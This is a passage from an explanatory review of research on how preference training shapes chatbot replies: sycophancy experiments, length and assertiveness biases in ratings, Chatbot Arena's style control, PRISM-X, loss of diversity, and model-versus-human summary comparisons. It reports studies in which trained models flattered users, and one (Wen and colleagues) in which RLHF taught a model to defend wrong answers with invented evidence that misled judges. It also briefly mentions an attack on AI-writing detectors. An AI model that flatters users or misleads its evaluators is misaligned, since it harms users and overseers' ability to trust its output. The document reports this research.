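In the first two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Some participants read GPT-4o's supportive reply and others read a critical one. According to a 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng and colleagues, the researchers produced the critical reply by having GPT-4o rewrite the supportive one to follow the human verdict's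 arguments while keeping the same style. Differences in prose are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues report that the supportive version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

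After the live chats, participants rated the supportive chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale, or 9%. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions, and they trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. The supportive replies to the imagined disputes also scored higher on quality, trust and willingness to return.

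The same participants came away more convinced that they had been right. They rated their own behaviour 1.04 points higher than the critical group rated theirs, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21% in one experiment and 28% in the other. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis of these, 75% of the critical group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the supportive group.

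People therefore preferred supportive advice and said they were more willing to return, and the advice was associated with a large difference in attitude. A developer who looked only at ratings would conclude that supportive advice made the product better. In one experiment, the researchers gave half the replies a friendly, human-like tone and the rest a neutral one. The friendly tone, however, had no significant effect on rated quality, willingness to return or participants' judgements of their own behaviour.

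The experiments compared support with disapproval and had no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the supportive replies and how much from the critical ones. Cheng and colleagues say that people often read neutral replies as agreement. The preference was also modest. A rise of 0.46 points, or 9%, implies that the critical chatbot still scored about 5 out of 7 for quality, even though it was instructed to treat the user's actions as morally unacceptable. Participants stated how willing they were to return, but nobody tracked whether they did.

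The study found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did and sided with the poster in 51% of Reddit disputes where the forum had found the poster at fault. If readers like being affirmed, AI advice has an advantage over honest human advice that doesn't depend on better prose. AI wrote all the replies in one of the imagined-dispute experiments, but participants who were told that a person wrote the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who were told that AI did. The label did not significantly change how far the advice swayed them.

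### Length

Longer answers tend to win comparisons, but only by a modest margin. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked at three preference datasets. In WebGPT, which has human judgements of answers to general questions, the longer answer was preferred in 56% of pairs. The figure was 60% in Stack, which has technical answers from the StackExchange forums and uses upvotes as the measure of preference. It was 63% in RLCD, a set of conversations whose labels are not human choices, because a language model was instructed to write both the good and the bad answers.

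Reward models trained on these datasets exaggerated the pattern. For WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt was 0.72, out of a maximum of 1. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward models learn. The models learned little from most pairs of answers and gave both answers close to even odds of being preferred. Their few confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer.

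The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning against each reward model. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared the reward before and after training within each band.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
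| Share of the reward gain left within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. An estimated 2% came from other changes, but that figure is shaky because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When a stronger penalty kept the trained model closer to its starting point, that share rose to 15%.

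The model in the bottom row of the table was trained with no information about human preferences. Its reward depended only on how close each answer came to a target length, yet it beat the starting model about as often as the normally trained model did. Language models judged these comparisons in place of people, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may themselves favour longer answers. Length does not fully explain the wins, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained model's. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented repetitive padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

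### Confident tone

Confidence can raise a text's rating and make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for overall quality, and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most. Factual errors and misreporting of the source material also lowered it, but by much less.

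The error marks were not fully reliable either. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a text under the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors and contradictions in it, even though the prompt does not change a text's facts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression of a text, which then influences their other judgments.

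They then used hidden instructions to make models write in either a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one, and in simple or complex language. The researchers checked a sample of the texts for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than normal ones, but the researchers found that the cautious texts contained fewer. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores.

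This correlation does not show that a confident tone causes higher scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. The cautious instruction was extreme, asking the model to respond as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers excluded refusals when they compared error rates. The experiment therefore shows that raters trust assured text too much, but not how they would treat an expert who admits a few real uncertainties. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary, since the models differed in many other ways.

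### Formatting and style control

Chatbot Arena's rankings came from votes alone, so a model could climb by writing long, heavily formatted answers. In August 2024, the site's operators introduced a version of the rankings that adjusts for style. It extends the Bradley-Terry model to predict each vote from the difference in strength between the two models and from differences in the length of their answers and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The regression can separate strength from style because a model's answers are sometimes longer than its rival's and sometimes shorter.

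Suppose one model wins 60% of its votes against another. That is a 70-point lead on Arena's scale, where 400 points means odds of ten to one. If the style-control regression attributes 0.25 of the 0.41 log-odds behind this lead to longer answers, the lead shrinks to 27 points. If the two models had written answers of the same length and format, the adjustment would have changed nothing. Style control therefore lowers the ratings of models whose answers are longer or more formatted than their rivals' and raises the ratings of plainer ones, by an amount that varies from model to model.

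In the operators' first analysis, length had a much larger effect than any formatting feature. Small models known for long, tidy answers, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The order still broadly matched the models' capabilities, so voters' preferences depended partly on style and a good deal on substance.

### Length and structure as real quality

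A reader who wants information may be right to choose the longer answer. It can include the exception that applies to their case, and numbered steps are easier to follow. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may reflect informativeness. If better models write more because their answers contain more useful information, style control removes some of the credit for that information as well as for padding. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers rated text with complex language slightly higher, and when the researchers checked it themselves, it had fewer factual errors.

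Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length bias, and their results give some idea of when this defence holds. They rebalanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then trained new reward models. On Stack, the resulting assistant wrote an average of 148 tokens instead of 257, and the simulated judges preferred its answers to the longer ones 57% of the time, so much of the extra length was evidently padding. On WebGPT, the rebalanced reward model predicted human choices only 53% of the time, down from 62%, which suggests that without length it had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

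Raters may have chosen longer WebGPT answers because they contained more of what the question asked for, or because they looked more thorough at a glance. Records of which answer won don't show why raters chose it. A better test would give readers the same facts at two lengths, or with and without headings, and later check what they had understood and whether they could use it.

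## Experiments that add preference training and measure the change

Raters' tastes matter to readers only if training passes them on to the model. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing the model before and after preference training.

### PRISM-X: a further dose of preference training

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison with people who had supplied the training data. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 chatbots for the PRISM dataset. The researchers used these ratings to train two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained the pooled version with DPO on everyone's ratings. The personalised version also learned a short code for each rater, equivalent to ten tokens, which the system places before the conversation to steer the model towards that person's taste. In September 2025, 530 of the raters, from 52 countries,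 came back to try both versions.

The experiment also tested two models that had not been trained on the PRISM ratings: the original Llama, and a Llama model of 8 or 70 billion parameters with a written description of the user in its prompt.

Meta had already trained the original Llama on human preferences, although Kirk and colleagues call it "Base", a word that usually means a model that has only been pretrained. Their experiment therefore measures only the effect of further preference training. If each round of training adds less than the one before, preference training as a whole has a larger effect than the figures below suggest.

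Each participant went through four rounds of conversation: one on any topic, one on something they valued, one on a controversial subject and one on their emotional wellbeing. Each round began with a single message, and all four models replied to it side by side under labels such as "Model A". The participant picked a favourite, chatted with all four for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated the conversations. The models' positions on the screen changed at random, and participants did not know which model was which.

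On the first reply, participants chose the personalised version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. The pooled version's odds ratio against the original was 1.31, equivalent to being preferred in about 57% of head-to-head comparisons. After the full conversation, its odds ratio for being ranked first was 1.60, or about 62%.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the original version about 58, the pooled version 4.33 points higher and the personalised version 5.78 points higher. These effects, roughly 0.17 and 0.23 standard deviations, are small by the usual convention. Participants also rated the conversations as more engaging, by 5.93 points for the pooled version and 7.69 for the personalised one. For a weekly subscription, they bid $0.33 more for the pooled version and $0.43 more for the personalised one, and the average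 bid was just under $3. The researchers had told participants that a high enough bid would buy a subscription, but explained afterwards that they could not supply any.

Most of the gain came from the pooled ratings. Adapting to the individual added only 1.46 points to the preference rating, even though the participants came from many countries and had described different wishes for how AI should behave. The advantage was about the same in all four rounds, including the one on emotional wellbeing, which the 2023 instructions had not covered. This suggests that people have fairly similar tastes in chatbot replies. Kirk and colleagues add that returning participants may have raised the same subjects as two years earlier, in which case the pooled version had partly adapted to them as well.

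Participants' behaviour changed much less than their ratings. In a conversation on a free topic with the original Llama, they typed about 2.9 messages and 181 characters. With the pooled version, they typed 0.03 more messages and 6 more characters, and neither difference was statistically significant. They were also not clearly more likely to answer the pooled version first after reading the four opening replies. The personalised version did slightly better, with 0.10 more messages, 13 more characters and 14% higher odds of being answered first.

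Participants found the pooled version more engaging, but they did not have longer conversations with it. This may be partly because they were told to talk to every model enough to form an opinion, so they could not abandon a dull one and had little reason to keep talking to a good one.

### How much of the advantage is length

PRISM instructed the chatbots to keep their answers under 50 words, partly so that raters would not reward length. The tuned versions still learned to write more. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original Llama, a difference of about eight words. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose a reply, so the 49-character difference predicts odds about 25% higher, which is most of the pooled version's 31% advantage.

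The table shows the advantage over the original Llama before and after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

| Measure | Pooled version | Personalised version |
|---|---|---|
| First reply chosen, odds ratio | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.46 → 1.14 |
| Ranked first after the conversation, odds ratio | 1.60 → 1.19 | 1.70 → 1.19 |
| Preference rating, in points | +4.33 → +2.54 | +5.78 → +3.26 |

The first reply gives the cleanest comparison because all four models answer the same message. When length is held fixed, the pooled version's advantage in that reply disappears, while the personalised version keeps a small one. After a whole conversation, a bit more than half of the rating advantage remains with length held fixed. These later figures are harder to interpret because people who like a model may talk to it more and so get more text from it.

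As with Arena's style control, the adjustment also removes credit for useful content. Eight words are enough for a concrete example, a warning or a compliment.

### What the tuned models wrote differently

To see what else had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, score each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Specificity meant concrete, tailored content rather than platitudes. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, unearned flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend, such as by claiming shared experiences. The researchers compared the two tuned versions with the other two models taken together, then estimated how many rating points were associated with each trait, holding the other traits and length constant.

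Multiplying the two figures gives a rough idea of where the higher ratings came from.

| Trait | Change after tuning | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, per 100 characters | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0 |

The products add up to about 6 points, close to the gap of almost 7 points between the average ratings of the tuned models and the others. Specificity and length account for roughly 4 of the 6, and sycophancy and relationship-seeking for a little under 2. By this estimate, the tuned models were rated higher mostly because they offered more concrete material, and partly because they were more agreeable and friendly. The estimates are based on correlations, so we can't be sure that adding one of these traits to a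 reply would raise its rating by the stated amount.

The increase in sycophancy is also small in absolute terms. The highest average score, from the personalised version, was only 3.09 out of 10. But sycophancy could grow within a conversation. When a user wrote a more sycophantic message, the model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic too, and the model's replies had a similar but weaker effect on the user's messages.

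Language models often replace people in experiments of this kind, as they did when Singhal and colleagues tested the effect of length. Kirk and colleagues tested this substitution by having GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's profile and stated preferences. Given the transcripts of the real conversations, GPT-4o produced the same overall ranking as people did, except that it swapped the two tuned versions, which people had ranked close together. But it identified the individual participant's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

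When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it ranked the first model in its list best in 45% of rounds and the last model best in only 7%. Judges like this can be useful for finding which version wins on average if the researchers shuffle the order, but they are much less useful for finding which people prefer that version.

### Approval and correctness

GPT-5.4 scored how specific the replies were, not whether they were true, so an invented date could raise a reply's score. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's approval could rise without the answers getting better.

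"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" reports an experiment on two tasks with known solutions, answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs. People with only a few minutes per item judged whether outputs were correct, from versions of a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF made the outputs more convincing to these judges but no more likely to be correct. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs.

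If half of the answers are wrong both before and after training, a 24-point rise in the false positive rate increases overall approval by 12 points. A company that tracked only approval would conclude that the model had improved, even though it gave no more correct answers than before.

Wen and colleagues also found that, on the reading questions, the model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. Its programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed the few tests that the judges had time to write. Nobody had instructed the model to deceive, but arguments and programs that the judges accepted earned more reward, so training made them more common.

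The result is two years old and comes from models much weaker than current ones. It also depends on tasks that people can't check properly in the time they have, and readers with more time and a search engine are harder to fool. A year later, *Machine Bullshit* found that ratings and honesty diverged in a similar way, which supports the general point but does not repeat the original experiment.

Preference training made the text more persuasive in the narrow sense that more readers came to believe an answer was right. But the gain came from presentation, and it was largest where readers most needed protection from a wrong answer. PRISM-X did not check whether replies were accurate, so some of the specificity its participants liked could also have made replies more convincing without making them more accurate.

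### Training against a rubric

The audits of preference data suggest that human choices reward agreement only modestly, and often where agreement is justified. An AI judge can build the same bias into the reward without anyone intending it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took 3,602 values that appear in AI conversations and selected 20, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy.

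Some of the rubrics equated kindness with deference. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validate the user's views and marked down answers that challenge them. The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, each value also had a second rubric that rewarded its opposite.

The team used reinforcement learning to train a separate version of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model, against each of the 40 rubrics. After 1,000 steps, each version answered about 3,300 test messages written to get it to agree when it should not.

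Versions trained on rubrics that rewarded the value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 37.89% for a version trained with a neutral judge and 36.93% for versions trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap of 2.95 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates is a difference between two kinds of training, so it doesn't show how much agreement rose from the model's starting point.

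The gap was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew fairly steadily, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, and had not levelled off by the end of training.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had chosen the values to produce this effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, some gaps were positive and others negative. So a rubric that rewards a pleasant quality does not always teach sycophancy, and the rubric's wording matters a lot. The reward did not use human preferences, so the experiment is better evidence about AI judges than about RLHF.

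Besides training, information about the user can also increase a model's agreement. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A chatbot that remembers its user may therefore flatter that user more than it would from training alone.

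### A reward model that reduced sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found that the direction of the effect can depend on the reward model. They asked the chatbot OpenChat-3.5 to comment on poems. The user claimed to like the poem in one version of the request, claimed to dislike it in another, and gave no opinion in a third. GPT-4 judged whether the comments written after each opinion were more positive than those written without one. The larger the difference between the "like" and "dislike" versions, the more the chatbot was adjusting its comments to suit the user.

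They then applied best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of up to 32 responses. Sycophancy rose with the number of responses when they used UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on both human and AI-generated preferences. It clearly fell when they used Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on AI-generated preferences.

Papadatos and Freedman suggest that preferences generated without direct human input may reflect less of the human taste for agreement, or that Starling-RM may be too small to have learned it. They acknowledge that the model that generated Starling's preferences was itself prone to sycophancy, which counts against the first explanation. The two reward models differ in both size and training data, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is correct.

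Reinforcement learning against the same reward model, Starling-RM, had a different effect from best-of-N. Starling-LM, which its developers trained this way from OpenChat-3.5, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. Sharma and colleagues had similarly found that best-of-N reduced some kinds of sycophancy that reinforcement learning increased. Best-of-N results can therefore be a poor guide to the effects of full training.

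The team's main proposal was to train a small classifier to detect signs of sycophancy in the reward model's internal activity, then subtract the classifier's score from the reward. With this change, UltraRM also selected comments that were less sycophantic as the number of draws grew. The classifier needed only about 400 labelled examples. The method requires access to the reward model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems. But it shows that a developer can keep optimising for a reward while reducing the flattery that comes with it.

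### Less variety

A rater who compares two answers has no reason to reward variety, because variety is a property of many answers. The standard training objective implies that variety will shrink. Suppose a model asked for a short story has five possible endings and uses each a fifth of the time. Raters like them almost equally, with rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and would choose the best ending over the next best only 56% of the time. Training still raises the favourite ending's share from 20% to 43% at β = 2, and to 71% at β = 5. The chance that two stories end the same way rises from 20% to 29% at β = 2, and to 56% at β = 5.

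Experiments have found the same tendency. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind PRISM-X, compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. They report that models trained with RLHF performed better on prompts unlike those in training, but gave substantially less varied answers to the same prompt. By some measures, their answers to different prompts also became more alike, which is harder to justify than repeating what may be the best answer to a single prompt.

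Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, followed the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning to RLHF. Meta had released the model without RLHF, so this comparison avoids the problem with PRISM-X's "Base". The two tasks were answering questions from the StackExchange forums and following general instructions. For the second task, the preferences came from language models that imitated human raters.

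They report that RLHF improved the quality of the text and made it more detailed and structured. It also made the text longer and more repetitive, with less variety in sentence structure and meaning. The text was also easier for AI-writing detectors to recognise. One of the detectors, GPTZero, measures how predictable the words are and how much the sentences differ from one another, and people tend to vary their sentences more than models do.

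A version of a model that scores better on the usual measures can be further from human writing in rhythm and range. The usual preference reward has no term for sounding like a person or for varying from one answer to the next. Other rewards need not have this effect. Xu and Zubiaga cite an attack in which reinforcement learning taught a small model to help a larger one imitate human writing and evade detectors.

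Finished chatbots are uniform too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 requests that each have many good answers. They found that models tend to repeat themselves when given the same request again, and that models from different companies often give very similar answers.

PRISM-X gave GPT-4o profiles of participants from 52 countries and told it to chat casually as each of them. GPT-4o's conversations were far more alike than the participants' own. It kept returning to subjects such as work–life balance, remote work and universal basic income, while the participants also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. On a ten-point scale of naturalness, the participants' messages averaged 7.28 and GPT-4o's averaged 2.27. The participants wrote in fragments and made mistakes, while GPT-4o's messages were polished and wordy.

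Neither of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference training. Models may resemble one another because they learned from much the same web pages, or because developers trained them on answers from the same few chatbots. GPT-4o's safety training may also explain why it avoided the topic of abortion. The experiments that compare the same model before and after preference training are better evidence about the cause, though they used much smaller models.

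### Markdown and em dashes

Readers who think they can spot AI writing often point to headings, bullet points, bold labels and em dashes. There is reasonable evidence that preference training contributes to the layout. Lambert's example from Tülu 3 gained lists and bold labels after DPO, and Xu and Zubiaga's finding of more structured answers after RLHF fits this. Neither result shows how much of this formatting originates in preference training. Pretraining data already contain a lot of formatted text, and the example answers in supervised fine-tuning often come from chatbots that format heavily.

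The evidence that preference training is responsible is weaker for em dashes. PRISM-X scored six traits of the replies and their length, but not their punctuation, and the sycophancy experiments did not measure punctuation either. Training could have made em dashes more common even if raters did not like them. Em dashes could have increased alongside a trait that raters did like, as exclamation marks did in the earlier worked example, or a model could have learned them from its example answers. Anyone with an openly released model could count em dashes after each stage of training, which would show at which stage, if any, they became more common in that model.

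### Reading the same style every day

A reader who sees the favourite ending once may enjoy it. In the invented example with five endings, someone who reads ten stories from the model trained at β = 5 will see that ending about seven times, compared with twice before training. By the fourth or fifth story, many readers would presumably prefer a different ending. The training data don't capture this, because the raters judged each pair as if they had read no other stories. In principle, a style can win every comparison and still be worse to read for a month.

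The experiments described here did not test whether people tire of AI text over time. PRISM-X sessions averaged 52 minutes, and the people in the study by Wen and colleagues had only minutes for each answer. The detectors and diversity measures show that the text is repetitive, but not when the repetition starts to bother readers. Kirk and colleagues raise the question of time, and cite another of their studies as evidence that repeated exposure to relationship-seeking AI can create emotional attachment. If that is right, familiarity might make a chatbot's friendliness more attractive even as people tire of its prose.

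The nearest thing to evidence on weariness comes from PRISM-X, which brought back participants from PRISM. The share of returning participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025. When the researchers showed them their old descriptions of how AI should behave, 92% said these still reflected their preferences. They also preferred the models tuned on ratings from 2023. They had evidently not turned against what they used to like, despite using language models much more. But people who had grown sick of chatbots may have been less likely to return for the second study, and those who did return used the tuned models for the first time that day.

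## Trained models and human writers compared on summaries and answers

In most of the experiments above, readers compared versions of a model with one another, not with a person. Both parts of the strong claim can be tested by having the same readers judge texts written for the same task by a person, by a model that has had only supervised fine-tuning, and by that model after preference training. If the strong claim is right, readers will prefer the person's text to the supervised model's, and the preference-trained model's text to the person's. If they prefer both models' texts to the person's, supervised fine-tuning was already enough. If they prefer neither, preference training may still have narrowed the gap.

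The clearest examples of this design are from 2020 and 2021, when OpenAI tested models far weaker than today's. These studies are therefore better evidence of what preference training can add than of how current chatbots compare with people.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post under the label "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 123,169 posts with summaries of 24–48 tokens. More than half came from one relationship forum. The supervised models learned to imitate the posters' summaries. For preference training, the team gathered about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them and ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

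In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, raters had favoured summaries that the researchers thought were poor. This time they supervised the raters closely. New raters were paid to do practice comparisons, and after some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing two summaries, and without having seen the post, raters wrote down what they thought each one meant, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On a sample of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

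A preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the posters' own summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The strong claim predicts this pattern. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%.

In one of the posts, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for a date the next day, when he will cycle to the beach with a woman he met at a festival. His own summary mentions the beach, his three-year relationship and how terrified he is. The supervised model's summary mentions the beach and when he met her. The preference-trained model's summary mentions that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling to the beach, that he wants tips and that he is nervous and excited. It covers more of the post, and coverage is where raters saw the largest improvement. They gave the 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model's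 summaries a perfect score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

Fuller summaries also tend to be longer. Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, much as Arena's style control does, and the larger preference-trained model's summaries still beat the posters' own about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

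Another disadvantage for the supervised models was that they learned from summaries Reddit users had written quickly, while the preference-trained models also benefited from thousands of hours of careful judgement. A fair test of the two methods would have required people to spend the same number of hours writing good summaries, and then a supervised model trained on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that collecting such summaries would have cost too much. The gap between 43% and 61% therefore combines the effects of learning from comparisons and of better data.

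They also tested over-optimisation, using human judges rather than the model that Gao and colleagues later used. They trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time, and raters compared the results with the posters' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until predicted scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The two main preference-trained models had KL divergences of 14 and 18 from their starting points, compared with 250 for an over-optimised model whose summaries the team published.

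The final reward models also had odd biases. Most of the training posts asked for advice. On a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't want advice, the smaller reward model scored a summary higher in about 66% of cases when "What should I do?" was added to the end. The larger one made this mistake in about 25% of cases.

### News highlights and the first three sentences

The team next ran the Reddit-trained models on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. The human-written summaries were the bullet-point highlights published online with the articles. Raters scored overall quality from 1 to 7.

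| Summary | Quality | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |
| T5, supervised training on news highlights | 5.92 | 316 |
| Human-written highlights | 5.54 | 314 |
| 6.7B model, supervised training on news highlights | 5.40 | 300 |
| 6.7B model, preference training on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
| 6.7B model, supervised training on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |

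Preference training on Reddit posts improved the news summaries a good deal, but they still scored below the highlights. T5, an 11-billion-parameter model with no preference training, scored above the highlights, as did the first three sentences of the article. The length of those three sentences helped their score, but Stiennon and colleagues estimate that the sentences would have scored 5.68 even at the length of the highlights.

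The researchers suspected a mistake, so they looked at the 20 comparisons out of 143 in which raters had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher than the highlights. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because whoever wrote them expected readers to have seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information not in the article. They may have worked well on the web page but were poor summaries.

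The Reddit summaries have a similar weakness. Posters wrote them casually for readers who could see the full post, but raters judged how well each summary would serve someone who could not. A 61% win rate against these summaries is therefore weak evidence about how model text compares with human writing in general.

### WebGPT

A year later, another OpenAI team paid people to write the human text. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Nearly all the questions came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Contractors, most of them with a university degree, used the same browser to search, save quotations and write answers, taking about 15 minutes per question. The team trained a supervised model to imitate roughly 6,000 of these demonstrations, and a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. The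 best system generated 64 answers to each question and chose the one the reward model scored highest.

This system's answers beat the contractors' 56% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. They beat the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. For the Reddit test, the team removed the citations from the model's answers, hired new raters and gave them only brief instructions.

Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with contractors more meaningful than the one with Reddit. Reddit answers rarely cite sources, so their accuracy is hard to check, and their style differs enough to make blind judging difficult. Many questions also attract only a few low-effort answers. The drop from 69% to 56% suggests that the contractors wrote stronger answers than the Reddit volunteers, although the raters and their instructions also changed.

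The best of 64 answers, chosen by the reward model, beat the imitation model's single answers 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model beat the imitation model only 58% of the time, and combining it with best-of-N selection added little benefit. Careful tuning of the imitation model closed much of the gap the team had first seen between it and reinforcement learning.

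The team did not report a direct comparison between the imitation model's single answers and the contractors', but the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate. If best-of-64 wins 68% against imitation and 56% against the contractors, imitation alone should win about 37% against the contractors. This again fits the strong claim, provided that raters applied the same standards in both sets of comparisons. Nakano and colleagues argue that human feedback was essential because they would not expect imitation alone to pass 50%, though they concede that it might, since a model can be more consistent than the people it learned from.

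The comparison was uneven, though, because each contractor submitted one answer, while the system wrote 64 and submitted the one with the highest score. The discarded drafts may not matter to a user who wants a good answer, but a test of whether the model writes better than people should also compare its answer with the best of several contractors' answers.

Raters judged whether each claim was common knowledge or was supported by a reliable source among those cited, without researching the claim themselves. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for choosing sources that raters will find convincing, even if those sources don't reflect the evidence fairly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common misconceptions, 75% of the best system's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Both figures were better than GPT-3's, but the system fell short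 of human performance.

### Commissioned news summaries

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compared good human summaries with those of Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The researchers used a trial round to choose six freelancers with experience writing blog posts or marketing copy, and paid them $4 per article. The freelancers summarized each article in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter, which took an estimated 12 to 15 minutes.

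Crowdworkers rated the freelancers' summaries, the model's summaries, and the reference summaries from the two standard news datasets. They scored coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Faithfulness is the share of summaries they considered true to the article.

| Source | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
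| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |

Instruct Davinci appears far better than people when it is compared with the existing references. It loses nearly all of that lead when it is compared with the freelancers' better writing, where it is slightly behind on coherence and slightly ahead on relevance and faithfulness.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a blind comparison of 100 pairs of summaries, each with one by the model and one by a freelancer. The model's summaries averaged 52 words and the freelancers' 53. Six annotators judged every pair. Overall they liked the two kinds of summary equally, but they hardly agreed on individual pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.07. Each annotator fairly consistently preferred one style or the other, and these preferences cancelled out in the average.

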